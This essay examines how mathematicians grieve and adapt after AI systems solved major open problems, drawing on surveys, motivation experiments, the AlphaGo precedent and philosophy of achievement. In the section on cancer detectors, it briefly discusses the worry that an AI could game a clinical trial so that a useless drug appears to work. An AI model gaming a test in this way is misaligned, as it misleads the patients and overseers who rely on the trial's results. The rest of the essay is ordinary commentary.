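| Question | Negative answers | Positive answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics | 70% lower | 9% higher |
| Getting a tenure-track job | 76% harder | 7% easier |
| Motivation to do research | 77% less | 10% more |
| Using AI for research | 55% dislike it | 31% like it |

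A tenure-track job is one that can lead to a permanent professorship.

None of the questions was directly about grief. The closest was about how people would feel if AI solved a problem they had worked on. Of the 264 who answered, 86 said they would be very unhappy and six said they would be very happy. So about a third expected a feeling that might reasonably count as grief, although people tend to overestimate how much a future event will upset them. The Hindi news outlet Aaj Tak reports that 59% worried about whether mathematics would still be a rewarding career in ten years.

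The 70% figure counts everyone whose chance of staying had fallen by any amount, so it doesn't mean that 70% plan to leave. It includes people who went from 95% to 90% as well as people who have already applied for jobs elsewhere.

If the respondents were a random sample, the margin of error on that figure would be between five and six percentage points. But they volunteered, and nobody knows how many people saw the form and ignored it. If only one in five replied, and none of the others had changed their minds, the true figure would be 14%. That assumption is extreme, since unhappy people ignore forms too, but it shows how much the true figure depends on the people who didn't answer.

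The survey has one clear advantage over the testimonies on Proofs and Prompts, which is that the answers were anonymous.

The mood was better at the July congress, before Navier–Stokes, but the mathematicians who spoke to Understanding AI there included prominent professors, who have less reason to worry about finding a job.

### What the respondents wrote

Brandenberger and colleagues also published about half of the written comments, which they picked at random from those whose writers had agreed to publication. This makes the comments a fairer sample than the reactions journalists chose to report.

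Some of the comments support what Strogatz said about shared work. One respondent loves talking about unfinished research but is now afraid to, because they have seen AI announcements kill collaborators' papers. One of those announcements was of a proof that θ(p_c) = 0, the percolation conjecture that Duminil-Copin had hoped a young mathematician would settle. In another case, a lab had agreed to work on a problem with little help from AI. A visiting graduate student heard them present it, put it into an AI model without warning them, and sent the head of the lab a proof.

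Strogatz feared that AI would solve the problems that bring people together. These comments suggest it can also drive people apart while problems are still open, because they stop telling each other what they are working on. One respondent expected doing mathematics to become "way lonelier".

Other respondents described losing interest in parts of the work. One spent two weeks on a technical proof that turned out to be wrong, and AI immediately found a much shorter proof. The respondent was upset and decided to stop doing such proofs alone. Another worried about the value of papers written before AI, because a model could probably now produce many of them from a single prompt.

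Many of the comments express exhaustion, anger at AI companies or, very often, uncertainty about jobs, rather than grief. One commenter was tired of hearing tenured professors talk about the value of understanding, since such talk did nothing for the next generation's anxiety. A few thought the future of mathematics mattered little compared with the risk that AI will kill everyone.

The comment closest to Strogatz's claim came from a respondent who thought much of the resistance to AI was emotional. The respondent wrote that many mathematicians are "grieving and adjusting" and expected many of them to feel better with time. This supports Strogatz's claim, because someone who thinks the grief is partly irrational has little reason to exaggerate how common it is.

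Other respondents were content. One was relaxed about AI taking over discovery because personally pushing the frontier forward had been exciting but never the main point. "I just wanted to know", the respondent said. Another got stuck much less often thanks to AI's suggestions, but found it hard to keep looking for a sixth idea when they already had five.

### Other reasons to leave

Young scientists in the United States had lost confidence in academic careers before AI solved any famous problem. In March 2025, shortly after the Trump administration began cutting science funding, Raffaella Sadun of Harvard Business School and her colleagues surveyed 916 doctoral students and postdocs in biomedicine. Their paper, *Before the Exodus?*, reports that barely half said they were likely to stay in academia, down 22 percentage points from the share who said they had felt that way six months earlier.

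That survey has weaknesses of its own. The team contacted more than 13,000 people, according to Harvard Gazette's *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S.* (2026), so the results include only about 7% of them. The researchers also asked people to recall how they had felt six months earlier, and someone who is anxious now may remember the past as better than it was.

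Still, the drop is large, and AI had little to do with it. Most of the mathematicians who answered the MIT survey were also based in the United States, and the question about staying in academia did not mention AI, so some may have been thinking partly about funding. But the question covered only the previous couple of months, when the big news in mathematics was AI, and funding can't easily explain why three-quarters felt less motivated to do research.

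Enrolment would be better evidence than intentions, because people often say they might leave and then stay. No enrolment figures can show an effect yet. Most students who want to start an American doctorate in autumn 2027 apply around December and January, so the first class to have chosen mathematics after Navier–Stokes has not yet enrolled.

### Scientists who save seven hours a week

Larger surveys of scientists have mostly focused on productivity. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, a research group that studies technological progress. They said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they spent on more research. Nearly half used AI every day.

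Nearly half also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, according to *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026), Gamble's interview with Codreanu. AI makes it quick to think of a hypothesis, but someone still has to grow the cells or run the trial. Hall also stresses that AI is helping less in the laboratory, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. Codreanu told Gamble that discovery still depends on tasks AI may not yet do very well.

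This helps explain why a biologist might be happier about AI than a mathematician. A growing backlog of hypotheses gives a biologist more to do, and most of the new work needs a person at a bench. A mathematician's hypothesis is a conjecture, and a model that can suggest one may also be able to prove it and write the Lean code. In that case the AI has also done the test, and the only work left for a person is reading the proof.

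None of the report's main findings concerns whether scientists enjoy their work more or less. The scientists estimated the seven hours themselves, and people often misjudge how long a task would otherwise have taken. Google sells AI to scientists and employs most of the report's authors, including the three who led it, so it has an interest in the conclusion that AI makes scientists productive. The finding about backlogs is less flattering to AI, which makes it a little more believable.

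OpenAI has published a similar study of researchers who use a free version of ChatGPT for academics. Of the 251 scientists it surveyed, 98% thought AI would speed up discovery, according to Al Bayan's *580 ألف رسالة تكشف أسرار استخدام العلماء لـChatGPT.. والنتائج مفاجئة* (2026). The participants had all signed up for the programme, so the survey mostly missed people who dislike AI.

Surveys that AI companies don't run can give very different results. When the journal Nature polled more than 1,900 researchers, nearly half felt broadly negative towards AI, and many felt pressure to use it so as not to fall behind. Researchers can feel this way even when AI saves them a lot of time. One respondent to the MIT survey was getting more done with AI but was "much more pessimistic about the future", because it might soon be better at the remaining tasks too.

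A more dramatic figure about scientists' enjoyment can't be used as evidence. In 2024 a doctoral student at MIT reported that 82% of the scientists at a materials company had become less satisfied with their work after AI took over much of the creative part. In May 2025, MIT said it had no confidence in the data, according to an editor's note on Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025). If the finding were real, it would be the best available evidence for Strogatz's account.

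### Experiments on motivation

Experiments can separate the effect of using AI from everything else going on in people's lives, which surveys can't easily do. The best-known experimental paper on this question, *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), reports four online studies involving office work, with 3,562 participants in total.

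Each person did two professional writing tasks in a row, such as a Facebook post, an email or a performance review of a junior colleague. Some participants used ChatGPT for the first task and worked alone on the second, while others did both alone. Dataconomy (2025) reports that after each task participants rated how motivated, bored and in control they felt, and that independent judges scored the quality of the work.

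People wrote better with ChatGPT, but the benefit did not carry over to the next task. When they went back to working alone, their motivation to do the task for its own sake fell by 11% and their boredom rose by 20%, according to Fortune (2025). They also felt more in control without the AI.

These effects are modest and may be partly due to contrast. Washing dishes by hand feels more tedious after the dishwasher breaks than it did before anyone owned one. Some mathematicians seem to experience something similar. One respondent to the MIT survey now sometimes asks AI to explain an argument instead of working through it, and finds it harder each time to work without help.

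Other studies, mostly of students, have found that AI raises motivation. *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on students' learning motivation*, a meta-analysis, describes several. In one, Iranian students of English who had help from ChatGPT ended up more motivated than a comparison group and wrote more accurately. In another, Chinese university students used Duolingo and other AI tools for eight weeks and became more motivated, apparently because they felt more in control and less anxious.

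*Effects of Gen-AI integrated science reading activity* reports a similar result among primary school children, whose enjoyment of reading rose when AI gave them personal guidance. The study covered one year group at one school, and the researchers did not assign the children at random, so the two groups may have differed in ways nobody measured.

These findings don't necessarily contradict the office experiments. The students were learning with AI help and generally still had it when the researchers measured their motivation, whereas Wu's participants had just lost it. AI may well make learning calculus more pleasant even if it makes writing the next email alone less so.

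The AI's role also seems to matter. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, a study of writers, found that people can become less satisfied when they play only a passive part in the early, creative stage of a task. Writers who were already skilled may suffer more when AI takes over that stage. Research mathematicians are extremely good at their work and tend to care most about the creative part, so on this evidence they could be among those with the most to lose.

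But a short office task is a weak stand-in for years spent on one theorem. Few people love writing performance reviews, so the participants probably had little intrinsic motivation to lose. They also had no history with the task, and no career or friendships built around it. If AI makes even this kind of work slightly more boring afterwards, it might have a much larger effect on work that people love. The effect might also be smaller, because someone who loves the work may keep doing it whether or not a tool is available.

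The experiments also measured a different kind of loss. Wu's participants used AI themselves and then had to do without it, whereas Zaremsky and Duminil-Copin were upset because somebody else had used AI to solve their problems. That can happen to people who never use AI. A closer experiment would give people a hard puzzle, let them work on it for weeks and then show half of them a machine's solution. Nobody appears to have tried this with research mathematicians, and volunteers would be hard to find.

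### Lee Sedol and AlphaGo

Professional Go players went through something closer to it in 2016. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory than the other. Many experts had thought computers were a decade away from beating the best humans. That March, in Seoul, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the greatest players of his generation, by four games to one.

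Lee retired in November 2019, aged 36. He told the news agency Yonhap that even if he became number one through frantic effort, there would still be an entity that nobody could defeat. In 2024 he told the New York Times that losing to AlphaGo had felt like the collapse of his whole world and that he could no longer enjoy the game. He said that people used to be in awe of creativity and originality, but that much of that had disappeared since AI arrived.

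His testimony closely resembles what mathematicians said in 2026, but AI was probably not his only reason for retiring. He had been in a long dispute with the Korea Baduk Association, which runs professional Go in South Korea, and younger players were overtaking him. He also kept competing for more than three years after the match.

Ke Jie of China, then the world's top-ranked player, lost all three of his games to a stronger version of AlphaGo in May 2017 and wept during the last one. He kept playing at the highest level for years and won several more world titles. Since the two most famous players to lose to AlphaGo were both distressed and one of them carried on, Strogatz's tears, or Duminil-Copin's, are a poor guide to whether mathematicians will stop doing mathematics.

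### How professionals played afterwards

Go players also got better. Minkyu Shin and colleagues analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021 in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (PNAS, 2023). For each move, they used a superhuman program to estimate the player's chance of winning after that move and after the program's own preferred move, and they rated the move higher when the gap between the two was smaller.

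By this measure, the quality of professional play changed little for decades, then rose sharply after superhuman programs appeared. The researchers also looked for when a player in each game first departed from every sequence in the earlier records. Players began to make new moves more often, and these tended to be better than before.

The study's findings call for some caution. A program judged the moves, so players who had learned to imitate programs would score well. This is less of a flaw than it seems, because the programs are much stronger than any person and their judgement is the best available. The study also compares two periods, and other things changed between them, although it is hard to think of one that would have improved professional play so suddenly.

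The result is encouraging for anyone who fears that people will stop thinking once a machine thinks better. But the study looked only at moves, so it can't show whether the players were happier. Lee Sedol lost his enjoyment of Go in the same years that his colleagues' play was improving.

Professional Go still had big tournaments and passionate followers in 2025. That January, Ke Jie met Byun Sang-il of South Korea in the final of the LG Cup, a major international event. Ke forfeited the second game after twice failing to put captured stones in the lid of his bowl, as a new rule required. He refused to finish the third after another penalty, and the Chinese Go association rejected the result. The bitterness of the dispute shows that people still cared which human won.

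Go's popularity is harder to interpret. The game had been losing players in Japan for many years before AlphaGo, so any decline since then would not necessarily be due to AI.

### Why a theorem is not a game

Mathematicians sometimes describe research as a game. In *Knowledge Collapse*, Harris recalls that Pierre Deligne, who won the Abel Prize, chose his career when he learned that "one could earn one's living by playing". When Stefaan Vaes received a Belgian science prize from the queen, he told her that mathematicians do mathematics because they like it. If enjoyment were the only reason, Go would be a reassuring precedent, since people still like playing it.

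Go differs from mathematics in that players can always start a new game. After AlphaGo beat Lee, he could still play Ke Jie as many times as before. Mathematicians can find new proofs of a theorem, but they can't reopen the question it settled.

Even before AI, mathematicians lived with the risk that a rival would solve their problem first. The loser would be miserable for a while and then find another problem. There were enough open problems for everyone because people solved them slowly. A new proof also often raised further questions, so in that respect mathematics was a little like Go, where players can always start another game.

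The more important difference may be that Go players can keep machines out. Programs can beat any professional, but they aren't entered in the tournaments, and organisers punish players who consult them. In 2020 the South Korean association suspended Kim Eun-ji, a 13-year-old professional, for a year for using AI in an online game. The Chinese association later banned another professional, Qin Siyue, for eight years for using AI on a phone during a national championship. These rules are enforceable because a game lasts a few hours and officials can watch the players. Nobody can watch a mathematician work on a problem for four years, and an outside company that solves it isn't breaking any rule.

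AI also affects lower-ranked professionals more in mathematics than in Go. Lee minded that he could no longer be the best in the world, but most professional Go players had never been the best. AlphaGo didn't change which opponents they could beat, and they can still win tournament matches. An ordinary mathematician was never going to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but could be the first person to prove some smaller theorem. OpenAI's October release took away that kind of opportunity, because a model may already have solved the only problem within the mathematician's reach.

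The comparison works better for the parts of mathematics that resemble a game. Students compete in olympiads, and friends set each other puzzles, as Strogatz and his old teacher did in their letters. People can enjoy these problems without being the first to solve them. Chess has become very popular online even though the best programs have been stronger than the best humans for about twenty years, and mathematics as a hobby could do just as well.

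Go players are paid for different reasons than research mathematicians, though. Sponsors and fans pay to see two people compete, so a match between programs is no substitute, however well they play. Universities and governments have no such reason to prefer a person when they pay for new theorems. One respondent to the MIT survey imagined an administrator choosing between a $40,000-a-year postdoc and $2,000 worth of AI for a professor, and had "no faith" that the administrator would pick the postdoc.

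## Arguments over what is lost when a machine finds the proof

Strogatz and others who grieve must value something about proofs besides learning which statements are true, because if that were all mathematicians wanted, 2026 would have been the best year of their working lives. They disagree about what else they value. AI companies could preserve some of the things they name by behaving differently, but probably not all of them.

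### Thurston and the field he emptied

William Thurston, an American geometer who won the Fields Medal in 1982, gave the best-known argument that mathematicians want understanding. In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, he imagined people printing out the first 10,000 prime numbers and realising that the list wasn't what they wanted. He concluded that "what they want is understanding", a line that Dan Margalit, chair of mathematics at Vanderbilt University, quoted in the Arizona Daily Star after the October release.

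Thurston had once emptied a field himself. In the 1970s he proved one major theorem after another about foliations, which divide a space into layers like the pages of a book. Within a few years most other researchers had left, and mathematicians were advising one another to stay away because Thurston was solving all the problems. He thought many good questions remained, but his papers were hard to read, and he had given people answers when they wanted a way of thinking. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into explaining his methods, and a large community grew up around them.

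Even a human who proves many theorems quickly can drive others away from a field. But Thurston's colleagues could have gone back to the questions he left open, while today's mathematicians have to worry that a model will answer those too.

Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago thinks the worry that whole fields will be finished is exaggerated. In a guest post on Tao's blog, which news.at's *Mathematik und KI* summarises, he calls OpenAI's papers badly written and some of them wrong. But he argues that solving a field's central problems marks the edge of current knowledge, and that thinking this finishes the field is as naive as thinking the periodic table finished chemistry. He also gives a less hopeful example. After mathematicians spent decades classifying the finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite symmetries, interest in the area fell, although rich questions remained.

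Open problems also give people a reason to build theories. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Grant Sanderson of 3Blue1Brown describes the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as a link between two "mountains" of ideas, one about elliptic curves and the other about modular forms. Mathematicians had to develop both theories before anyone could ask the question that connected them. If an oracle had told them in 1900 that Fermat was right, they would have learned one fact and perhaps lost a reason to develop new theories.

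Tao made a similar point in a lecture at Caltech three days after the October release. According to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*, he compared open problems to lighthouses, which help people explore but are not destinations. He said that further "blind optimization of problem-solving alone" is harmful to mathematics.

Comparing AI to an oracle is a little unfair, because AI supplies a proof as well as an answer. A machine that proved Fermat's Last Theorem would have had to develop the mathematics behind the existing proof or find a way around it. People could have studied what it did, though how much they learned would have depended on whether they could read the proof.

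### Reading the machine's proofs

OpenAI's 166-page paper on Navier–Stokes is a bad paper to learn from. Buckmaster, whose work it overtook, told NPR that it was terribly written. Gómez-Serrano, who had less at stake, made the more specific criticism that the paper doesn't show which parts are important, which are routine, or how an idea in one place feeds into another. A reader can confirm that each line follows from the one before and still not know what to try on the next problem.

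Knowing only that a blowup exists gives an engineer nothing to use. Buckmaster thinks a deeper understanding of Navier–Stokes would give researchers new tools for studying complicated flows, which could lead to better models of turbulence and of the lift on aircraft.

The computer check doesn't help with this and may complicate it. The Indian Express mentions a preprint arguing that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to the argument in its paper. If the preprint is right, the theorem would still be true, since Lean checked a complete proof of it. But someone who spent a month mastering the paper might understand a different argument from the one the computer checked.

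People have had more success with another AI proof. In October, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, had worked on since about 2009. The conjecture concerns equations of the form x − y = b, in arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a very large clock. It says that even when some choice of values satisfies 99% of the equations, finding values that satisfy just 1% of them is NP-hard, which means that no fast method can always do it unless P = NP. Computer scientists had already shown that, if the conjecture held, their best approximate methods for many practical problems could not be improved much.

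Moshkovitz spent several weeks doing almost nothing but studying the proof, according to a post by her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, on the blog collection Planet Musings (2026). She worked with other specialists, including Subhash Khot, who had proposed the conjecture. By the end of October she had given two whiteboard talks and was preparing a two-hour version for Austin. She planned to offer her "mental map" of the proof. She had identified its main innovation, a new kind of code, and two smaller tricks that might be useful elsewhere.

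The proof therefore did contain ideas that people could understand, and extracting them took only weeks. If each of the 372 families of results in the October release needed one expert for a month, the whole job would take about 31 person-years. A profession with tens of thousands of members could easily manage that, but many of these papers have only a handful of qualified readers, most of whom have other work to do. The physicist Matt Strassler, also on Planet Musings, fears that tens of thousands of such papers a month would bring mathematical science to a halt.

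### When AI explains better than people

Moshkovitz's group also had help from GPT-6 Astra. If a model can help experts understand a proof, a better model may soon explain it to them without a human guide.

An anonymous early-career mathematician, whose essay appears in another edition of Planet Musings (2026), thinks this has already happened. For more than a year, the writer has been asking GPT to explain proofs step by step, and says it does a phenomenal job. The writer therefore rejects the popular suggestion that mathematicians should concentrate on explaining what AI discovers.

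Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said at a symposium in the spring that people might outsource thinking within a few years but could not outsource understanding, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford symposium brings together Fields medalists and AI researchers* (2026). Tao proposed there that the test of understanding a proof is whether someone can give a talk about it and take questions. A person who learned everything about the proof from a chatbot could pass this test, but a brilliant explanation would not be enough if nobody had absorbed it.

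A machine that explains well would therefore save most of what Thurston valued, even if it left people like Strogatz with less to do.

People can also find an answer long before anyone understands it. In Patel's interview *Terence Tao*, Tao describes how Johannes Kepler worked out three laws of planetary motion from years of observations but could not explain any of them. Decades later, Isaac Newton explained all three with a single theory. The Riemann hypothesis may be in a similar position now.

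Mathematicians also have to want to look for a better explanation. OKDIARIO's *Los matemáticos avisan* contrasts two predictions on this point. Gowers foresees enormous progress that the community can't absorb, leaving an archive of nearly forgotten results. Litt imagines a vast library that comes with guides, where trying to understand the books raises new questions. Newton wanted to explain something nobody else could, but a student who expects AI to find the simpler proof next month may not bother looking for it.

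### Cancer detectors and dogs

Barzilay, whose work on mammograms Strogatz and Townsend describe in *Big Math*, challenges Strogatz on different grounds, arguing that people don't need to understand a cancer detector if it saves lives.

Doctors already use drugs without fully understanding how they work. Tao had suggested that patients offered a cancer cure designed by AI would want to know that a human expert understood it. The oncologist Vinay Prasad, in *Terrence Tao does not understand cancer medicine*, replied that every patient on Earth would take the drug if it had succeeded in a large randomised trial. Oncologists still debate how the common drug docetaxel works in prostate cancer. Prasad would not want surgery without the anaesthetic sevoflurane, though nobody fully knows how it puts people to sleep.

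Some readers thought Prasad had missed the point, and that Tao was worried about an AI that made a useless drug look successful. In *Can AI ‘hack’ a cancer clinical trial*, Prasad agreed that this was possible but said people already do it, for example by giving the comparison group poor treatment. He thought most patients would still take the chance.

A good trial shows that a drug works without showing why, much as Lean does with the truth of a theorem. Barzilay is right that a patient can do without the explanation when the test is reliable, but understanding helps people notice when it isn't. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues found that programs trained to spot pneumonia on chest X-rays had learned to recognise which hospital an image came from, and that they often did worse on images from other hospitals. Someone who knew what such a program was relying on would have trusted it less.

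Some questions don't allow a trial. Margalit asks what people would do if a machine reported that someone had tampered with an election. They would want to see the evidence, since nobody can run the election a thousand times to find out how often the machine is right.

Strogatz replies to Barzilay that knowledge has value in itself. This is compatible with her view, because a hospital can use a detector today while researchers spend ten years working out what it responds to. He and Barzilay would disagree only if the hospital had to wait for the researchers, and Strogatz has welcomed medical AI too warmly to want that.

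He also compares trusting such systems to a dog's trust in its owner. Most dogs benefit from that trust. A dog gets its vaccinations without knowing what a virus is, and it would be no healthier if it refused to go to the vet until it understood. But the dog can't check whether its owner is competent or kind, and it can't leave if the owner is incompetent or unkind.

For now, people are in a better position than the dog. They can count how many cancers a detector misses and check a proof in Lean on their own computers. The comparison would fit better if AI systems also designed the trials and wrote the proof checkers. It also depends on the owner being unable to explain, since a dog can't understand viruses. If AI can explain its reasoning to people, they are more like children, who grow up to understand what the doctor was doing.

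Unexplained answers have some use in pure mathematics too. Many theorems began with the words "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and in November mathematicians could drop that condition without understanding any of Alpöge's code.

### Archimedes' letter

Thompson called Strogatz to find out what kind of grief this was. He wondered whether mathematicians were like a boy who spends an hour building a tower of blocks and then watches his big brother smash it. He also wanted to know what writers like himself could expect. He calls the feeling "technological grief", meaning mourning for an activity or identity that a technology has displaced.

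Thompson's essay divides science into craft and conversation. The craft is paying attention to the world and asking the right questions about it. The conversation takes place among scientists, living and dead, when they build on an earlier result or say it isn't quite right. Thompson thinks the combination makes humans unusual. Chimpanzees in West Africa have cracked nuts with stones the same way for 4,000 years, while people have gone from clay tablets to rockets because each generation starts where the previous one stopped. He thinks OpenAI did brilliantly at the craft in October but interrupted the conversation.

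He based this partly on the letter to Eratosthenes that had made Strogatz's voice break. In it, Archimedes writes that "there will be no lack of discoverers" to add to the known theorems, and Strogatz reads this as Archimedes inviting others to stand on his shoulders. If a machine solved all the remaining problems, no one could take up that invitation.

The letter introduces *The Method*, in which Archimedes explains how he found his theorems about areas and volumes. He imagined cutting shapes into thin slices and balancing them on a lever. He didn't regard this as proof, and he proved the results separately by geometry. But he told Eratosthenes that a proof is easier to find once you have some idea of the answer, and he gave part of the credit for a theorem about cones to Democritus, who had stated it without proving it.

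Archimedes thought an early answer helped with a problem rather than spoiling it, and he hoped later mathematicians would use his method to find theorems that had not occurred to him. On this reading, a machine's answer could continue the conversation if it came with a method people could use. Moshkovitz's talks are an example, since she took something from a machine's proof and passed it on to colleagues.

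The conversation has also survived worse interruptions. In the thirteenth century someone scraped the ink off the only surviving copy of Archimedes' *The Method* to make a prayer book, and mathematicians had invented calculus without it by the time scholars recovered the text in 1906.

Thompson may give up the craft too easily. If craft is a scientist's way of paying attention, a model that proves theorems on its own doesn't practise it for anyone, and people could lose the craft too. A novelist whose computer writes better novels still has readers to talk to, but may miss writing. The quiet thought Chu grieved for in October is closer to Thompson's idea of craft than to his idea of conversation.

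### The guild objection

The critics who call mathematicians a guild and tell them to "suck it up" can point to many other trades that machines displaced. Handloom weavers also had skills, traditions and friendships, and few people today would give up cheap cloth to bring back that way of life.

The objection is partly right about motives. The anonymous early-career mathematician writes that the only application of mathematics worth caring about is "to feed my family", and is impatient with colleagues who talk about understanding. The writer had solved so many open problems with GPT Pro in a month that publishing the solutions would mean ten papers in a semester, and wanted to know what would now count towards tenure. This is a worry about a job, as a weaver's was, but it comes from someone without tenure, who has few privileges to protect.

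Mathematicians are also an unusual guild because they publish their proofs and let anyone submit one, instead of keeping their methods secret and stopping outsiders from practising. But for centuries almost nobody could contribute to mathematics without years of training. AI has changed that, and the best example is Crouzeix's conjecture.

Michel Crouzeix proposed it in 2004. It concerns matrices, which are grids of numbers that stretch and turn vectors. The norm of a matrix is the most it can stretch a vector. Its numerical range is a region of the complex plane, made up of the values x\*Ax for every vector x of length one, where A is the matrix and x\* is the conjugate transpose of x. Crouzeix conjectured that for any polynomial p,

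‖p(A)‖ ≤ 2 · max |p(z)|, where z runs over the numerical range of A.

The number 2 can't be any smaller. The two-by-two matrix with a 1 in the top right corner and zeros elsewhere has norm 1, and its numerical range is a disc of radius 1/2, so both sides of the inequality equal 1 when p(z) = z. In 2017 Crouzeix and César Palencia proved the inequality with 1 + √2, about 2.414, in place of 2, but progress then stalled.

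Shanmu Jin, a neurosurgery resident in Beijing with little formal training in mathematics, gave the problem to GPT-5.6. Jin adapted a prompt that OpenAI had used for other problems, according to Infobae's *Dejó trabajando a la IA durante 16 horas y resolvió un problema* (2026). The model could not use the internet. It had to assign subagents to different approaches, have other subagents look for flaws in their ideas, and continue until it had a complete proof. It ran for about 16 hours without help. According to MathWorld, Alex Townsend, Strogatz's co-author on *Big Math*, checked the result with Anne Greenbaum, and Crouzeix also checked it.

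Eight days after Jin's paper, Emiel Lorist and Felix Schwenninger posted another proof, only five pages long and closer to the field's usual methods. They had also used GPT-5.6 to explore strategies. Schwenninger told ter Denge, in *UT researcher cracks 20-year-old maths problem*, that nobody solves such a problem alone and that they had only put in the final piece of a puzzle. His account makes the work sound very much like a conversation in which a medical resident and a chatbot took part.

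The blog post *Crouzeix-Conjecture has fallen* on Quantum Calculus calls the conjecture a beautiful problem that a machine has reduced to junk, though it admits that people can digest the proof. But it is hard to see why the world should have waited longer for a qualified person to find the answer.

Strogatz accepts some of this criticism. He compared mathematics to Wimbledon, with its white clothes and polite crowd, and the AI companies to the US Open, which is brash but more democratic and less elitist. This is generous to the companies, because access to their models is unequal. Jin used a model that any paying customer could use, but the October results came from one that OpenAI had not released. Strassler complains that personal connections already give some scientists access to tools that others can't get, and calls it the old boys' club again with billionaires in charge. If the best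 models stay private, AI will have opened mathematics to outsiders just as an even smaller group takes control of it.

The guild objection is a fair reply to anyone who wants the public to pay mathematicians to keep rediscovering what a machine can produce for a few dollars. But it gives no reason to think that the grief is insincere or that nothing valuable has been lost, since the weavers also lost something when their neighbours got cheaper shirts.

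### Three mathematicians and one theorem

Jin's proof raises the question of what Jin achieved. The philosopher Gwen Bradford offers a useful way to answer it in her 2015 book *Achievement*. She argues that an achievement consists of a difficult process and a product that the person competently causes. A process is difficult if it takes a great deal of effort, and a person causes the product competently if they understand well enough how their actions bring it about. For example, tripping and knocking over an enemy's radio mast is not an achievement, even though the result is good.

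In *Automation, work and the achievement gap* (2021), John Danaher and Sven Nyholm argue that when a machine does most of a job, the outcome may be excellent while the people involved contribute too little to count it as their achievement. They call this an achievement gap, which mirrors the better-known responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and no person seems to deserve the blame.

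Suppose Anna asks a model to prove a conjecture, goes to bed and finds a correct proof in the morning. She caused the proof to exist, because nobody else had asked for one. But it took her little effort, and she can't explain why the proof works, so on Bradford's account she hasn't achieved the proof. If she had spent six months designing the agents and learning which instructions misled them, she would have achieved something difficult, but her achievement would be a good system for finding proofs, not the proof. Jin and Alpöge both fall somewhere between these cases. Alpöge had a mathematical idea of his own before Claude overtook him.

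Ben spends three months on the model's 100-page proof. He finds the main idea, cuts the detours and ends up with ten pages that a graduate student can follow. His achievement is this explanation, and it meets both conditions because the work was hard and he knew what he was doing. If a newer model could have written the same ten pages in a minute, his effort was no smaller, just as a climber's effort is no smaller when there is a cable car to the summit, but other people have less reason to thank him.

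Clara knows that the conjecture has been proved, but she has avoided reading the proof. Four years later she proves it herself. Bradford counts this as a full achievement. Unlike earlier mathematicians, she never had to wonder whether the conjecture was false, but most of the difficulty remained. Bradford also thinks that an achievement can be valuable even when its product isn't, which is why people can admire someone for winning a game.

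Danaher and Nyholm would probably rate Clara's work lower, because they also count the value of what a person produces. The world already had the theorem, so unless her proof is clearer or uses a new method, she has added little that anyone else can use. This disagreement is close to the centre of Strogatz's grief. If only effort and skill matter, mathematicians can keep nearly everything by not reading the answers. But if it also matters that other people needed the result, Clara can't recover what she would have had by proving it first.

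The physicist and blogger Matt von Hippel thinks even private satisfaction becomes less secure. He writes on Planet Musings that someone could hear about a problem you are tinkering with, tackle it on a whim and get so far ahead that you could never catch up on your own. Clara was lucky that nobody spoiled the proof for her in four years.

In an April essay, qsimeon (2026) argues that grinding through hard problems may build insight in a few people at the limits of human thought, but that for everyone else "the suffering was mostly just suffering". Bradford doesn't have to defend suffering, because what she values is people using their abilities to the full, which a student can do on a problem the teacher solved years ago. The essay is more convincing about doctoral students who never enjoyed the struggle and only wanted the degree than about Strogatz's friends.

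### What a better release could have saved

Some of the losses would have disappeared if OpenAI had solved the same problems in October but released the solutions well. It would have told the people working on each problem in advance, cited their papers properly, listed its failures, and published only proofs that a specialist could read.

In *Slopocalypse*, Peter Woit of Columbia University complains that OpenAI didn't even bother to ask its own model to organise the 722 papers. He thinks the company was collecting the credit that mathematicians give for solving problems. Fewer papers, written with more care, would have avoided most of the unreadability and taught people more, but they would have earned OpenAI fewer headlines. Some of the difficulty comes from the technology, however. Alpöge's Lean code would still have been 17 million lines long if he had waited a year to release it.

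On 3 September, five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao published a case study that anticipated this kind of loss and used Navier–Stokes as its example, as eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026) recounts. In it, a company with enormous computing power runs the whole search in private, and the problem is technically solved while mathematics gains almost nothing. Tao objected to the secrecy as much as to the machine. OpenAI's successful agents produced about 130 billion tokens, or units of text, according to NPR. That is far more than anyone could read, but it presumably includes many of the instructive dead ends that a human search would have left behind. A company could publish such records and let other people's models search them.

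Conduct also caused most of the damage to trust. In a September post quoted by Willison (2026), Tao warned that researchers might stop sharing promising ideas, which would reverse centuries of open science. OpenAI could reduce that fear by promising to leave people's current projects alone. It set up its mathematics advisory group that month but in effect told NPR's readers not to expect such a promise, since the group has no say over how fast the company pursues new results. Even if OpenAI made the promise, it would not bind rival companies or someone using ChatGPT on a phone during a seminar.

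These losses come from what the models can do, and even a more considerate release would not have prevented them. The October problems would still have been solved, and Clara would still have come second. AI might still learn to explain proofs, and Anna would still have had nothing to do but type. A slower release would have given people time to prepare, and a doctoral student might have been able to finish a thesis first.
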